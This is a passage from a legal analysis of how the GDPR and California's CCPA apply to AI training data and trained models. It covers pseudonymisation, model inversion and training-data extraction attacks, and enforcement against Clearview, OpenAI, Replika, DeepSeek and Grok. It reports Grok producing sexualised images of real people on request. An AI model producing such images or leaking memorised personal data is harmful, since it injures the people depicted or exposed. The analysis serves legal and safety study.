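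Digital rights groups read the ruling differently. EDRi's *When data relate to us* says it reaffirms earlier case law and that pseudonymised data remains personal because re-identification is possible. This is right for the controller that keeps the key, but as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that such data need not be personal for every holder. Chiara describes the Digital Omnibus proposal as an effort to codify the Court's recent case law on the definition of personal data, particularly this ruling, although White reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition.

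### Could the definition cover almost everything?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova has argued that the Court's approach could make almost any data personal. Purtova's example, as Veale and colleagues describe it, is a smart city that uses weather readings, along with other data, to profile people's behaviour. The readings identify nobody, but they could relate to particular people by purpose and effect, because the city uses them to evaluate those people and the results affect them. Purtova offers this as a warning, because a law that applies to everything becomes impossible to follow. But if weather data can be personal, a regulator who wants to control dangerous data might try to bring pathogen data under the GDPR without new legislation.

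Veale and colleagues leave the dispute open. They accept that Purtova has identified an absurd consequence of a very broad definition, but point out that the Court has changed the definition's scope from one case to the next. *EDPS v SRB* partly answers the problem, because it confirms that data relating to people is not personal for a holder who has no realistic way to identify them. This would exclude many holders of sensor readings. However, the same judgment confirms that data can relate to a person through any one of its content, purpose or effect, so it does not narrow what "relates to" means. EDRi would have regulators ask whether data describes, affects or targets human lives, which is true of a great deal of data.

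Even on the broadest reading, the argument does not extend to virus data. Purtova's weather readings become personal because the city applies them to people it is already tracking. A measurement of how well a mutated virus infects human cells could one day affect millions of people, but nobody can identify them in advance, so the data fails the identifiability test.

### California's definition and its exclusions

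The CCPA's basic definition of personal information is about as broad as the GDPR's. The California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) defines it as information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably associate or link with one. The examples include browsing history, recordings, biometric information and inferences about a person's character. A lawyer would next check the exclusions, which remove much more than the GDPR does.

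The largest exclusion is for publicly available information, which has three forms:

- information lawfully available from government records;
- information that the business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public;
- information made available by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience.

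The CCPA also excludes truthful information of public concern that a business obtained lawfully. Its exclusion for publicly available information does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge, even if that information came from a photograph on an open website.

Deidentified information is also excluded, but only if no one could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one, which takes more than deleting names. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data deidentified, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. According to IRMI's *Further Amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, patient information that meets the federal standard for deidentified health data has its own exemption, which it loses if someone re-identifies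 it. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) reproduces a separate section that forbids businesses and other persons from re-identifying such data, except for listed purposes such as medical treatment.

Suppose a company copies a billion web pages to train a language model. News stories, property records, open blogs and public social media posts would mostly fall outside the CCPA, even when they name people. A friend's account of someone's illness might also fall outside it, if that person had not asked the friend to keep it private. The CCPA could still cover messages copied from a closed group, or medical files that a hacker had dumped online, because the company would struggle to show that it reasonably believed anyone had lawfully made them public. The GDPR would cover the personal data on all of these pages.

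Legislators have tried twice to narrow the exclusion. Under the June 2024 version of AB 1008, information that a business had gathered by automated mass extraction would not have counted as publicly available. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records industry associations' objections that public information does not become private because of how someone accesses it, and that the change would violate the First Amendment. The bill's author removed the provision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have deleted the third form of publicly available information, which covers disclosures by other people, but a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026.

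### Is a trained model personal data?

If a developer deletes a training dataset but keeps the model, whether the law still applies depends on whether the model is itself personal data. Veale and colleagues first argued that some models are personal data, at a time when lawyers generally regarded models as intellectual property.

Their argument relies on two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker who has a model and a few facts about the people in its training data recovers more facts about them. In one experiment, researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition system so well that skilled online workers could pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a person's record was in the training data. This can still reveal sensitive information, such as a dementia diagnosis if every record came from someone with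 dementia.

Veale and colleagues compare a vulnerable model to pseudonymised data, with the model as the coded file and the attacker's other facts as the key. They wrote when European law appeared to treat all pseudonymised data as personal. After *EDPS v SRB*, their comparison suggests that a model could be personal data for those who can realistically get the key, but not for others. They conceded that they knew of no such attack outside research, and they thought it arbitrary for people's rights over a model to depend on a security flaw.

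The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection took the opposite view in July 2024, arguing that large language models store no personal data. A model splits text into tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores numerical relationships between these fragments, which in the commissioner's view reflect patterns of language and contain no information about Mia Müller. The commissioner also argued that extracting training data takes expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison, so extraction may count as disproportionate effort, and that it may be illegal in Germany. On this view, a company can lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion about AI models in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports.

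The argument from fragments is weak, because a compressed file also holds text in a form that nobody can read directly. The Hamburg paper answers a version of this objection by noting that a key restores an entire encrypted file, whereas nothing restores a model's entire training set. But the GDPR protects each person separately, so recovering one person's telephone number is enough. The attack on ChatGPT that Gupta and colleagues cite recovered the details of dozens of people. The argument from effort is stronger, since *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB* both disregard unrealistic means of identification, but its strength depends on how difficult extraction is in practice.

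In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in their parameters. Regulators must judge each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that the model could produce it in answer to a query, even by accident. A model designed to provide personal data cannot be anonymous. The EDPB's examples include a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice.

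The EDPB expects regulators to consider more kinds of attack against a public model than against one that only a company's employees can use. Regulators should also look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Passing those tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may breach the accountability principle, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

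German regulators still differ on the facts. Unlike Hamburg, the federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* suggests a middle position, in which a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised because they appeared often in training, and users need the right prompt to retrieve them. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. This position fits *EDPS v SRB* better than either extreme, though it would give the same model a different legal status depending on who has it.

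California addressed the question in AB 1008, which the governor signed on 28 September 2024. The law provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting personal information. An earlier draft referred to the "model weights" of neural networks, meaning their learned parameters. Industry groups objected that weights are only mathematical values. The bill's author replied that a language model works like a compressed file, and that a business could otherwise escape the law by selling people's information inside a model, but agreed to change the wording. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) said the bill underscores that personal information can take various formats, which implies that the old definition already allowed for this. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, published a letter in which a coalition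 called even the revised clause inaccurate and misleading.

The new wording leaves open whether a model contains personal information. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that an AI system includes filters and an interface as well as a model, and that the act does not define "AI system". A legislative analysis suggested that a business could satisfy a deletion request by filtering what its system outputs. If the model itself contained the information, a filter might not be enough, and buying a model could carry the same duties as buying a database. A filter would also require the business to keep the person's details in order to block them. The public-availability exclusion still applies, so a system that could output only publicly available facts about people would probably not be covered.

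None of this gives regulators much control over dangerous abilities. The EDPB's opinion applies only to models trained on personal data, and its test is whether someone can recover information about a person from the model. An otherwise harmless model may therefore count as personal data if it has memorised a stranger's telephone number, while a model that has learned which mutations make a virus more infectious does not, unless it has also retained information about someone.

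### Six datasets under both laws

The table applies these tests to six datasets that could make AI systems more dangerous. The California results assume that the dataset's holder is a business large enough for the CCPA to apply, which excludes most universities and public hospitals.

| Dataset | GDPR | CCPA | What removing identities does to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped face images | Covered | Covered if used for recognition, otherwise doubtful | Removes most of it, but only if the faces go too |
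| Chatbot conversations | Covered | Covered | Reduces exposure, but leaves any dangerous advice |
| Human genomes | Covered for whoever holds the key, and often for others | Covered unless deidentified | Reduces exposure, but leaves the biology |
| Virus sequences linked to patients | Covered while someone can make the link | Covered unless deidentified | Nothing |
| Laboratory measurements of virus properties | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing |
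| Software exploit code | Not covered, apart from incidental details | Not covered, apart from incidental details | Nothing |

**Scraped face images.** A photograph relates to the person in it by its content, and face-search tools can make that person identifiable without a caption, so deleting names from the files does not take them outside the GDPR. California's law normally excludes a photograph that someone posted publicly, unless it counts as biometric information collected without the person's knowledge. The definition of biometric information includes face images from which software can extract a template, but it also refers to characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. A face-search company clearly meets both conditions, but a developer training an image generator on the same photographs could argue that it has no interest in who the people are. On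 that reading, California's law covers the reference collections that make recognition dangerous but may not cover ordinary training images.

**Chatbot conversations.** The company that runs a chatbot can usually link conversations to accounts, and after *EDPS v SRB* a user's opinions clearly relate to that user. Removing account names is often not enough, because people type their own names, employers and illnesses, and those of others. Private conversations are not publicly available, so California's law also covers them until the company has properly deidentified them. If a virologist asked a chatbot how to make a virus grow faster, a thorough clean-up would remove everything about the virologist but keep the question and answer, the parts that could help someone make a weapon.

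**Human genomes.** Article 4(1) of the GDPR lists genetic factors among the things that can identify a person. A biobank that keeps donors' names holds personal data even if it stores the names separately from the genomes. After *EDPS v SRB*, a researcher who receives only coded genomes has a better argument that they are not personal data in the researcher's hands. The argument is weaker than Deloitte's was, because the researcher can identify a donor from the genome if they can compare it with a database that contains the donor or a relative. In California, DNA counts as biometric information when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, and a genome that a business can link to a consumer is personal information in any case. The exemption for deidentified patient data could still exempt a large medical collection.

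**Virus sequences linked to patients.** A record that a named patient carried a particular strain is personal health data. The hospital that holds the key linking codes to patients must comply with the GDPR, and must tell patients who will receive their data, even if the recipients cannot identify them. A laboratory that receives only sequences and codes may hold no personal data. Adding dates and places can make the data personal, since a rare infection in a small town may point to one person. In California, a hospital company can use the exemption for deidentified patient data. Under both laws, a virus sequence can lose coverage even though the sequence itself has not changed.

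**Laboratory measurements of virus properties.** If the laboratory's file of viral mutations holds no patient details, it is anonymous from the start under the GDPR and does not describe a consumer or household under the CCPA. The name of the scientist who ran the experiment is personal data, but deleting it does not affect the results.

**Software exploit code.** An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software, often to break into a computer. The code may come with a programmer's name, stolen passwords or the internet addresses of targets, and the GDPR can apply to those details. A lawyer might try to extend *EDPS v SRB* to the code itself by arguing that a program, like a comment, expresses its author's thinking. Even if a court accepted this, the author would have to be identifiable, and people who publish exploits have good reasons to hide who they are and can leave their names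 off without affecting how the program works.

### Why removing names can leave the danger unchanged

Whether data identifies people is a good guide to its danger only when those people are the ones at risk, as with faces, voices and private records. Data about pathogens or software could harm people who don't appear in it. The GDPR therefore applies to a library card number that could harm almost no one, but not to measurements that might help someone start an epidemic.

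Privacy law also encourages controllers to take data outside its scope by removing personal details. A hospital that follows the data minimisation principle will strip patient details from a virus file before sharing it. This makes the file safer for the patients, but protein models learn from the sequences, so a developer who trains on the stripped file gets the same information about the virus as before.

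*EDPS v SRB* makes this problem worse. The GDPR still applies to the hospital that keeps the key, which has a reason to protect its patients, but it may not apply to an AI company that receives the coded sequences and will train a model on them.

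## Using the GDPR as it stands

Some dangerous datasets are plainly personal, such as face images, private conversations and virus sequences that a hospital can still link to its patients. A supervisory authority can already act on these, but whether it can do so because they are dangerous depends largely on who would be harmed. A fake nude harms the person in the photograph, who is a data subject, while a virus designed with the help of patient records could harm people who aren't in those records.

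Suppose a hospital company plans to train a model to predict which virus mutations make an illness worse, using 50,000 virus sequences, each linked to the medical record of the patient it came from. The GDPR applies because the company can identify the patients. The model would help doctors, but it might also help someone choose mutations for a weapon.

### What an authority can ask before training

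The company needs a lawful ground and, because the records contain health data, one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as the one for scientific research. If it relies on legitimate interests as its lawful ground, the EDPB tells authorities in Opinion 28/2024 to check that the company has a legitimate interest, that it needs this personal data to pursue that interest, and that the patients' interests and rights do not override it.

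An interest is legitimate only if it is lawful, precisely stated and real. The lawfulness requirement lets safety rules in other laws take effect within the GDPR. The EDPB says the relevant laws may include the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, which prohibits certain practices outright. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. A company that trains a model for that purpose can hardly claim a legitimate interest any more, so the authority would have no such interest to weigh. No EU law bans predicting the effects of mutations, so the hospital company would meet the lawfulness requirement.

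It must then show that no less intrusive method would work. The model does not need patients' names, so the authority could require codes instead. This would protect the patients and leave the model just as capable.

In the balancing test, the authority considers how sensitive the data is, what the patients could reasonably expect, and what the processing might lead to. Beyond privacy, the EDPB mentions risks to people's safety from malicious use of a model, and it suggests checking whether the developer has limited misuse such as deepfakes, phishing and disinformation. A developer that would otherwise fail the test can add safeguards that the law does not already require. For example, it can wait before using the data it collects so that people have time to object, and if it copies data from the web, it can leave out publications that might expose particular people to abuse or physical harm.

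Purpose limitation allows the authority to ask what the model is for. The EDPB expects developers to describe the type of model and its expected functions, even if they have not settled on a product. The hospital collected the records to treat patients, and training a model is a new purpose. But Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has suitable safeguards, so the company will try to present its project as research. The fairness principle also forbids processing that is misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably harmful to the data subject, and few patients would expect a throat swab to help train an AI model.

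Large-scale use of health data always requires an impact assessment. If a high risk would remain despite the company's safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it processes the data. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice. It can also ban the processing. This prior consultation is the closest thing in the GDPR to a licensing procedure. Its weakness is that the company itself judges whether a high risk remains, and therefore whether it must consult the authority.

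### Does danger to strangers count?

The GDPR is inconsistent about whose safety matters. Some provisions refer to "natural persons", which means everyone, and others only to data subjects.

| Provision | Subject | Whose risks or interests it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1(2) | Aim of the regulation | Natural persons |
| Article 6(1)(f) | Legitimate interests | The data subject, weighed against the controller or a third party |
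| Article 6(4) | Reuse for a new purpose | Data subjects |
| Articles 24, 25 and 32 | Safeguards, design and security | Natural persons |
| Article 35(1) | When a controller must make an impact assessment | Natural persons |
| Article 35(7) | Contents of the assessment | Data subjects, though safeguards must also take account of "other persons concerned" |

The argument for counting danger to strangers starts from the phrase "natural persons" in Article 35(1). The drafters wrote "data subject" throughout the regulation when they meant it, so "natural persons" should mean something wider. Recital 75 lists physical damage among the possible results of processing, and the fundamental rights the GDPR protects include the rights to life and bodily integrity. On this reading, the hospital company would have to assess the risk that its model helps someone start an epidemic. It also could not claim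 that epidemics are irrelevant to its patients, since they could be infected too.

The opposing argument relies on Article 35(7), which requires an assessment of the risks to data subjects. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities also referred to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, which they described as mainly privacy and data protection, though other rights may be involved. The legitimate interests test helps third parties even less, because their interests can count in favour of the processing but the text provides no way to count harm to them against it. For example, a company can argue that its model might save a future patient's life, but the test does not formally weigh the life of a future victim.

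Another problem is that the hospital's model would be almost as dangerous if the company trained it on records that no longer identified anyone. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, so the risks it addresses should come from that processing. It would be arbitrary to restrict the model because the patients were identifiable but not restrict one that was almost as dangerous.

Regulators' priorities suggest that they accept the narrower reading. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of its AI supervision. The report's observations on the technology fall under transparency, lawful grounds, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. None of these headings concerns a model that could help someone attack the public.

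The wider reading is convincing for impact assessments and safeguards, where the GDPR refers to "natural persons", but not for legitimate interests. An authority could reasonably require the hospital company to assess misuse and secure the model. It would struggle to defend a ban on training based only on the risk that the model might help an attacker harm strangers.

The dispute matters much less for faces and voices. The EDPB tells authorities to consider both the people whose data trained a model and the people whose data the model processes in use. If someone uploads a woman's photograph to an image generator, she is therefore a data subject even if the training set contained no pictures of her, and authorities can take full account of the danger to her under the GDPR.

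### What an authority can do about a finished model

When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer and impose other measures. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. The opinion also mentions erasing the model, if that is proportionate. Data subjects can request erasure of unlawfully processed data, and the authority can also order it on its own initiative (Velli, 2024).

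When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the consequences for later use depend mainly on whether personal data remains in the model. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* summarises three scenarios from the opinion. If personal data remains and the same developer keeps using the model, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, that company should first make suitable checks on how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, although it may apply to new personal data that users enter.

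The third scenario leaves a serious gap in controlling dangerous abilities. The hospital's model might retain nothing about any patient and still predict which mutations make the virus worse. The authority could fine the company for the training and order it to erase the patient records, but would have no continuing power over who used the model.

### Clearview AI

European regulators have used these powers against Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the web so that its customers, mainly American police forces, could identify strangers. In February 2022 Italy's Garante found that the company had no lawful ground for this, had failed to inform people, and had broken the rules on purpose limitation and on how long controllers may keep data. The Garante fined it €20 million, banned further collection and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy. Greece and France each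 imposed a €20 million fine later that year, and the Netherlands announced one of €30.5 million in September 2024.

Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, and authorities have struggled to collect the fines. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so the orders may have helped keep European police from using its service. But its collection of photos kept growing, and the system became no safer for Europeans whose faces are in it.

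### ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the lack of a lawful ground for training, poor information for users, inaccurate answers about people and the absence of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users. Within weeks it had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age verification, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The age check gave children some protection, but none of the changes affected what ChatGPT could tell an adult about weapons.

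The Garante's final decision came on 2 November 2024, with a €15 million fine and an order to run a six-month public information campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) sets out the alleged breaches:

- training without a lawful ground (Articles 5(2) and 6);
- an inadequate privacy notice (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13);
- no system for verifying users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1));
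- failure to notify the authority of a data breach on 20 March 2023 (Article 33);
- failure to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier (Article 83(5)(e)).

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken any of these rules. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it over to the Irish authority at that point. The Garante argued that OpenAI had committed the breaches before that date, but the court found this irrelevant.

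The Garante said in March that it needed to see the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal, and the court published that reasoning in May, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the unanswered questions, including whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. Under the judgment, a company from outside the EU can move a pending case to another EU country's regulator by opening an office in that country before the first regulator makes a final decision.

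### Replika and DeepSeek

Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered its American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, because the app had no effective age check and could give children sexual replies. The Garante also worried about emotionally fragile users. Luka restricted erotic role play that month and restored it for existing users in March. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million because, at the time of the first order, it had no lawful ground for processing the data, an inadequate privacy notice and no age verification. The Garante also found the age check Luka had since added deficient and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

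The Replika case came closest of the Italian cases to being about safety in the ordinary sense, because the Garante acted on what the chatbot might say to vulnerable people. It led to a weak barrier to children's use of the chatbot. The Replika fine also concerned conduct from the months when generative AI reached the public, which qualifies the Cross-Border Data Forum's claim that the ChatGPT fine was the only final GDPR decision about that period.

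DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a popular chatbot in January 2025. The Garante asked what personal data it collected and whether it used that data for training. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The order imposed no fine. It made the service less available but no safer, and anyone in Italy could still download the models DeepSeek publishes for free.

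### Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR regulator for X because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to permanently suspend the processing at issue, and the case ended in September. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into whether using public posts to train Grok was lawful.

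The Irish regulator intervened again in November 2026 over Grok Bot, an AI agent that X had used to gather material about other people. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), the regulator asked X to stop training AI models on this material, and X confirmed that it had paused. These interventions kept some personal data out of training but did not address what Grok could do with a photograph.

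In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in ordinary pictures. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had followed the principles in Article 5, had a lawful ground, had built data protection into the tool and had carried out an impact assessment.

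These questions bear directly on the danger, because a competent assessment before launch would have considered what users might do with pictures of other people, and the GDPR required X to reduce the risk or consult the regulator. Grok did become harder to misuse after X announced in mid-January that it would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But the change came a month before the Irish inquiry opened, amid public outrage and pressure from several governments, so the GDPR contributed little to it. The European Commission is also investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle treats that investigation as the real test, and asks whether Europe needs new rules on AI or better enforcement of those it has.

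Regulators have sometimes changed how a company trains its models without imposing a penalty. In June 2024 the Irish commission persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the model's output. Those changes made the model less likely to reveal people's personal details. Here too the regulator had bargaining power because it was unclear whether such training was lawful.

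### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus would remove much of that uncertainty. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 included a new Article 88c that named legitimate interests as a ground for using personal data in AI. In April 2026 a news report, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (Agence Europe), described a Council compromise text that opposed the new article. By 22 June the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) included the idea in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force. The position that the Council agreed on 21 October made it a full article again, numbered 88bis.

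Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the October text would let a developer use personal data to build or run an AI system on the ground of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The developer would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Whatever ground it chose, it would need safeguards and would have to respect the right to object under Article 21.

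Training data could include special categories of data, such as health data, only incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The position would also require companies to report data breaches to the regulator only if the breaches were likely to create a high risk, and would extend the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

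noyb calls this "digital expropriation". It argues that the profits of AI companies would normally outweigh people's rights, even for those who had never used an AI product and for messages they wrote decades ago. In its view the new references to safeguards and objections add nothing, because the GDPR already imposes both duties. Some governments had objections of their own. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Spain wanted companies to go on justifying their use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

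The Council's case is mainly economic. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White reports, and Helen McEntee, the foreign minister, promised that high standards would remain. There is also a legal case for the change, because developers already rely on legitimate interests and the EDPB accepts that they sometimes can. A clear rule would replace years of argument with different regulators.

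noyb goes too far when it says that processing for AI would become lawful automatically, since the balancing test would remain. It is right that the safeguards are largely old duties in new wording. It also describes the position as having Germany's support, whereas Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's complaints did not include the weakening of privacy. According to Cornelißen, its main criticism was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

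The European Parliament is still divided. Ströbele Romero reports that its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand of the Social Democrats and Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Salla wants a "real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The Parliament can't negotiate with the Council until it settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027, although national leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026. On 19 November a broad coalition published an appeal to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

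If the Council's text became law, the GDPR would do less to restrain AI training in general. A regulator could no longer argue that legitimate interests can never justify training on data from the open web. It would have to show that a particular project failed the balancing test, which takes longer and is easier to contest in court. The Garante's complaint that OpenAI had no lawful ground for training would be harder to bring against a developer that had documented its reasoning. The new article would not affect the Garante's other complaints, which concerned age checks, privacy notices and the data breach.

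The effect on dangerous data would be smaller, because the GDPR does little to restrict it now. The exception for sensitive data collected incidentally would not help the hospital company, which wants the health records. The changes on research might help it more. Under the June draft, a controller need not check whether research is compatible with the purpose for which it first collected the data, and the research may also serve commercial interests. That would make it easier to reuse patient records to train a model of viral mutations.

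The same draft would replace national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a single EU list, which the EDPB would draw up and publish. The EDPB could include the training of models on patient-linked pathogen data, and a common method for assessments could require developers to consider misuse. The marked-up draft shows both deleted and new wording, and one passage refers to whether a controller's interest benefits "society at large". If the final text keeps this phrase, it would strengthen the argument for weighing harm to society as well. But these changes would apply only to personal data.

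## Using California's privacy law as it stands

The CCPA lets a business train a model on personal information without first choosing a lawful ground, so California's regulators have to rely on narrower rules. These rules limit how a business may reuse information, let consumers have it deleted, and, since January 2026, require businesses to assess certain risks in advance. They cover only personal information, so they would not apply to the laboratory's file of viral mutations.

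### Reusing data for training

The main limit on reuse is the CCPA's rule that a business may use personal information only in ways that are necessary and proportionate to a permitted purpose. Which purposes are permitted without consent depends largely on what consumers would expect. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) base that judgment on the consumer's relationship with the business, the type of information, its source, and how clearly the business explained its plans.

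In one of the regulations' examples, a cloud storage company uses customers' information to develop an unrelated face recognition service. Customers expect the company to use their information to provide storage, and the link between that expectation and the new service is weak. By the same reasoning, the software company that wants to train a model on help-desk conversations has a good case if the model will answer customers' questions, but a poor one if it will imitate the customers. This rule is the CCPA's best tool against a developer that obtained data lawfully and then wants to build something dangerous with it. But expectations depend partly on disclosure, so a business can strengthen its position by announcing its training plans prominently.

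To judge whether a use is proportionate, a regulator considers the minimum information the purpose requires, the possible negative impacts on consumers, and any safeguards against those impacts. Since the CCPA protects all Californians, a regulator could argue that these impacts include a model helping someone start an epidemic. The weakness of this argument, as with its European counterpart, is that the model would be almost as dangerous if the company had trained it on deidentified records.

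### Requests to delete and to limit

Under the statute, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, the right to delete covers information about a consumer "which the business has collected from the consumer". A developer that bought a person's records, or copied them from someone else's website, can argue that it collected nothing from that person.

If the right applies, the business must erase the information, deidentify it or aggregate it. It must also tell its service providers, and anyone to whom it sold or shared the information, to delete it. It need not notify those it sold to or shared with if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

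Deleting a conversation from a training file does not change a model that has already learned from it. AB 1008 recognises that AI systems can contain personal information, which helps a consumer argue that a deletion request also covers the model. The developer could reply that training turned the conversation into aggregate information, but this is unconvincing if the model can still repeat the person's details. A stronger reply is that retraining a large model for one person would take disproportionate effort, meaning effort that significantly outweighs the foreseeable impact of a refusal on the consumer. A business that never set up adequate procedures for handling requests cannot use this second reply.

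Even a successful deletion request would rarely make a model less dangerous to the public, because one person's records contribute little to its general abilities. Deletion works best against imitation of that person, as long as the business has not already learned what it needs from the records or passed it on.

Consumers can also limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but the regulations exempt several uses. A business may use such information to improve its own services if that use is necessary and proportionate. The right also does not apply if the business is not trying to infer characteristics about a consumer. Suppose a messaging company trains a model on private messages to write persuasive emails, which would also make the model useful for phishing. The company could argue that the right does not apply because it infers nothing about the people who wrote the messages.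 Those people would then have to rely on the rule about reasonable expectations.

### Which AI training needs a risk assessment

The agency's board adopted the new rules on 24 July 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They require a risk assessment before a business uses personal information to train:

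- technology that will make significant decisions about consumers without human involvement;
- face recognition or emotion recognition;
- other technology that verifies people's identity, or that identifies or profiles them by physical or biological characteristics.

Significant decisions are those about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The duty applies only if the business intends to use the technology in one of these ways, which includes letting others do so or advertising that use. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that the duty applies even if nobody ever uses the system on the people whose data trained it.

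The agency's first draft, published in November 2024, went further and included language on artificial intelligence, deepfakes and generative models. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft turned a limited privacy law into "broad AI regulation" and asked the agency to remove its restrictions on training. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency removed that language and added the intent test to simplify matters for businesses "at this time", which leaves room for stricter rules later.

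As a result, a company that trains a general language model on its users' conversations does not have to assess the risks just because it is training a generative model. It may still need an assessment for another reason, such as selling personal information or processing sensitive information. That assessment would start from how the company uses people's data, and the rules don't require the company to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

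### Which harms count

The regulations give a broad range of examples of negative impacts on consumers, including discrimination, financial loss, damage to reputation, and emotional distress from the disclosure of intimate images without consent. They also list physical harm, for example from processing that "creates the opportunity for physical or sexual violence". A company developing face recognition should therefore consider whether a stalker could use it to find someone.

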